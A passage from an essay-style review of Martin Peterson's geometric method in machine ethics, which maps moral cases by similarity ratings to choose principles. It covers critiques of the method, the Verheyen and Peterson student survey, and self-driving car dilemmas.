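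*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly against treating human preferences as basic and rationality as the maximisation of expected utility. Peterson's method would be one alternative, but it still needs utilities in some cases. If the nearest paradigm is a cost-benefit case, somebody has to supply numbers for the costs and benefits the car compares. Neither the autonomy principle nor a ban on killing would help in a fatal dilemma, because every option kills somebody and so ends their freedom.

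The car would also have to judge how similar its situation is to each paradigm case, and it would have no time to survey a few hundred students before a crash. *Cheaper Spaces* suggests estimating people's similarity ratings from existing maps of word meanings, some of which approximate human judgements quickly and cheaply. That could help a company that has a written description of a problem, but a car would first have to turn its sensor data into such a description, including the morally relevant facts. Shea doubts that the method can work as an algorithm, and finds that competing factors still have to be weighed in another form, for example when people disagree about which paradigm case is closest.

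### Similar in what respect?

In *The Ethics of Technology*, another review of the book, Shrader-Frechette objects that it makes no sense to ask how morally similar two cases are without saying in what respect. One person might compare their fairness and another their potential for catastrophe. Averaging their answers would be like averaging one person's estimate of a car's weight with another's estimate of its speed. Lokhorst (2018), in *Martin Peterson*, makes the same objection and lists well over a hundred virtues that people might have in mind.

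Peterson replied in 2018 that his critics were unfamiliar with multidimensional scaling. Researchers who use the method often deliberately leave open the respects in which people should compare cases, because it can reveal what people care about without asking them to put it into words. This answers the charge that his procedure is eccentric, but it doesn't show that everyone was judging the same kind of similarity.

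The map's axes have no labels, so a researcher has to interpret them. Peterson reads them roughly as freedom, uncertainty and time, which Shea finds plausible but a bit speculative. On an ordinary map of this kind, the software doesn't fix the direction of the axes, since rotating the map leaves every distance unchanged. A researcher could turn the map until the axes suited a favourite theory. Rotation matters less for choosing a principle, because the regions rotate with the points.

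Lokhorst also asks why Peterson uses five principles, and why these five. Four or six would divide the map just as well, and Peterson could have included maximin, the basis of Leben's rule. The tessellation can't show that a principle is missing, because every case has a nearest paradigm, however far away it is. A car choosing between its passenger and three pedestrians may not be much like censorship, biofuel or a shuttle launch, but the method would still assign it to one of the five principles.

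The way a case is described may also determine which principle people choose. Shrader-Frechette points out that Peterson's case about greenhouse gases mentions only sustainability, so it is no surprise that most people chose that principle. Had the description mentioned that poor countries cause the least pollution and suffer the most harm, more people might have chosen fairness. Real problems seldom raise only one concern. In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022), Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues studied posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Most of the dilemmas combined at least two topics, such as family and money, and the verdicts had no simple relationship to the moral concerns in the stories.

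A deeper problem is that resemblance doesn't seem to explain why an action is right or wrong. If releasing the robotaxi update is wrong, it is because the update might kill cyclists, not because the case is 3.00 away from the Challenger launch. *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken* lists a similar complaint among the standard objections to case-based ethics, along with the objection that different paradigms lead to different conclusions. The paper defends a version of this approach that compares each case with two or more paradigms.

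Peterson can answer that the principle explains the verdict and the distance only selects the principle. But we still need to explain why precaution is the right principle for this case. If the reason is that the danger is serious and unproven, a designer could write that condition down and wouldn't need the map. If nobody can state the reason, the map might still predict people's judgements, but it wouldn't justify them.

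### Ten cases and 475 students

Verheyen and Peterson tested whether people agree on how similar moral cases are. They surveyed 475 engineering-ethics students at Texas A&M and kept the answers of 392. Most of those excluded had failed attention checks or admitted making too little effort. Each student rated the similarity of all 45 pairs of ten cases and chose a principle for each case. One group chose the principles first, while the other rated the similarities first. The researchers had picked two cases for each principle and tried to avoid superficial similarities. For example, the two autonomy cases were about internet censorship in China and fracking in Texas.

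The table compares the stress of the resulting maps with that of maps made from random numbers. The researchers counted a map as better than chance if its stress was below the cut-off.

| | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Principles first | 0.155 | 0.088 |
| Similarities first | 0.167 | 0.088 |
| Cut-off | 0.174 | 0.092 |
| Average for random numbers | 0.235 | 0.140 |

All four maps narrowly passed. They also passed a second test, which shuffled the students' own ratings to see how often chance would produce as good a fit. The two cases for each principle lay close together in both groups, so the pattern doesn't depend on having seen the principles first. The two-dimensional maps mixed the autonomy and fairness cases together, and only the three-dimensional maps separated all five principles.

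The intended principle was the most popular choice for every case, but by very different margins.

| Case | Intended principle | Chose it: principles first | Chose it: similarities first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger launch | Precaution | 86% | 82% |
| Censorship in China | Autonomy | 83% | 81% |
| Biofuel | Sustainability | 73% | 76% |
| Rural broadband | Fairness | 65% | 66% |
| Cost of CO₂ emissions | Cost-benefit | 46% | 55% |

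Some of this agreement may come from the wording. The question in the fracking case is whether it was right to restrict the "independence, self-governance and freedom" of property owners, and the autonomy principle contains the same three nouns. Students could have matched the case to the principle by these words, without thinking much about fracking.

Individual students agreed much less than the averages suggest. Only 9 per cent chose the intended principle for all ten cases, and the average correlation between two students' similarity ratings was 0.29 in one group and 0.23 in the other. Verheyen and Peterson stress that the averaged ratings were nevertheless extremely reliable, at 0.99 on a scale where 1 means that another group of the same size would give identical averages. But a standard formula relates this reliability $R$ to the number of people $k$ and the average correlation between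 them, $r$:

$$R=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

$R$ is 0.99 with 173 students and a correlation of 0.29, and it would still be 0.90 if the correlation were only 0.05. High reliability therefore doesn't resolve Shrader-Frechette's objection. If half the students had judged fairness and the other half the risk of catastrophe, the averages could have been just as stable without describing anyone's view.

A better reply uses *individual differences scaling*, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) lists among the popular variants of the basic method. It starts with one map for the whole group, then stretches or squeezes the axes by weights that fit each person. If someone's ratings had nothing to do with the group's map, their weights would be close to zero. No student's were, which suggests the students used some of the same considerations but gave them different importance.

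People who share the same map of cases can still reach different verdicts if they weight its axes differently. In the robotaxi example, suppose someone gives the horizontal axis twice as much weight as before. The distance to the cost-benefit case becomes √(2² + 3²) = 3.61, while the distance to the Challenger launch becomes 6, so this person would apply the cost-benefit principle.

When the researchers kept only one case for each principle, which can be done in 32 ways, most of the resulting maps were no better than chance. Verheyen and Peterson conclude that the structure comes mainly from the closeness of the two cases for each principle. They see no theoretical problem with needing several paradigm cases. But the borders between principles depend on the longer distances between different paradigms, which the map captures less well. The method is therefore least reliable for new cases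 near a border, where a designer most needs guidance.

However, a map based only on how often students chose the same principle for two cases had much the same overall shape, so the longer distances seem to carry some information. None of the ten cases was about a self-driving car's behaviour, so we don't know where a fatal dilemma would appear on such a map.

### What the numbers mean

Being able to call two cases close or far apart doesn't show that moral similarity has a size. Verheyen and Peterson got similar maps from a version of the software that uses only the order of the ratings. With 45 pairs, the order alone restricts the positions of ten points a good deal, so the similar maps suggest that the result doesn't depend on treating the gap between ratings of 2 and 3 as equal to the gap between 5 and 6.

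The sizes of the distances are harder to interpret. In Peterson's first survey, cases 5 and 7 were 0.9 apart and cases 5 and 8 were 2.5 apart. By the triangle inequality, cases 7 and 8 should have been at most 3.4 apart, but the students' average was 4.4. That gap is hard to attribute to the number of students. Adding 1 to every distance would remove the inconsistency, since 5.4 is exactly 1.9 + 3.5, and the software used in 2020 allows such adjustments. But it would also change the ratios between distances. The distance between 5 and 8 would fall from 2.8 times the distance between 5 and 7 to 1.8 times. Statements such as "twice as similar" therefore have no fixed meaning. Peterson says it is not self-evident that moral similarity behaves like ordinary distance, though he thinks the assumption is defensible for his data.

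His rule for choosing a principle doesn't need such statements, because it depends only on which paradigm case is closest. Researchers could ask people which paradigm a new case most resembles, without drawing a map. They would need the map if a paradigm case were an average position, since there may be no actual case at that position for people to compare.

A single measure of moral distance also has to combine how alike two cases are in many moral respects. *It Simply Does Not Add Up* argues that there is no good way to combine similarities in different respects into one overall similarity. The argument can draw on Arrow's theorem, with the respects taking the place of the voters. Suppose the robotaxi update resembles three paradigm cases to different degrees, and the third is a rocket launchpad that endangers a nearby village without compensation.

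| Respect | Most similar | Second | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the danger is | Challenger | Launchpad | Car safety features |
| Who bears the danger | Launchpad | Car safety features | Challenger |
| How many lives it could save | Car safety features | Challenger | Launchpad |

The update is more like the Challenger launch than the launchpad in two of the three respects. By the same count, it is more like the launchpad than the safety features, and more like the safety features than the Challenger launch, so no paradigm case is closest overall. *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow* (2013), which is about similarity between possible worlds, is less pessimistic. It argues that overall similarity can depend on separate respects, but only with extra assumptions about how to measure each one.

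People who rate the similarity of two cases directly don't report any such cycle, because a rating is a single number. But to choose that number, they have to weigh a difference in uncertainty against a difference in who bears the danger, and the rating doesn't show how they did so. Peterson hoped to replace this weighing.

Some researchers measure the distance between moral notions without asking anyone for ratings. *Morality is Non-Binary* (2024) represents each text as a list of 1,024 numbers and uses the angle between two lists to measure how similar they are. Averaging over many labelled texts shows how close one moral notion is to another. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares the directions that represent notions such as care, fairness and loyalty inside language models. These distances are well defined, but they describe how texts and models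 represent morality. A designer would need a further reason to think that two notions with a small angle between them call for the same action.

Verheyen and Peterson accept that nobody can derive what people ought to do from a description of what people think, but they see two uses for a map of people's similarity ratings. It can show whether people consistently apply the same principle to cases they consider alike. It can also help with new cases, if the ratings are reasonably accurate on average.

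The second use depends entirely on that assumption. Agreement is weak evidence for it because averaging doesn't remove mistakes that people share, as with Condorcet's voters. Experts don't always agree with Peterson's choice of paradigms. Shea reports that only 41 per cent of the professional philosophers Peterson surveyed applied the sustainability principle to a climate case that Peterson treats as a paradigm for it. Peterson suggested that this was because many of them were Americans, who tend to be sceptical about climate change, but Shea finds that explanation unlikely.

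Ratings could also reflect most features of two cases accurately but omit the one that matters. Thomson's bystander and footbridge cases share so many features that someone could reasonably rate them as very similar. But anyone who agrees with the opposite verdicts she gave in 1985 has to rate them as far apart because of the moral difference that the distance was supposed to reveal.
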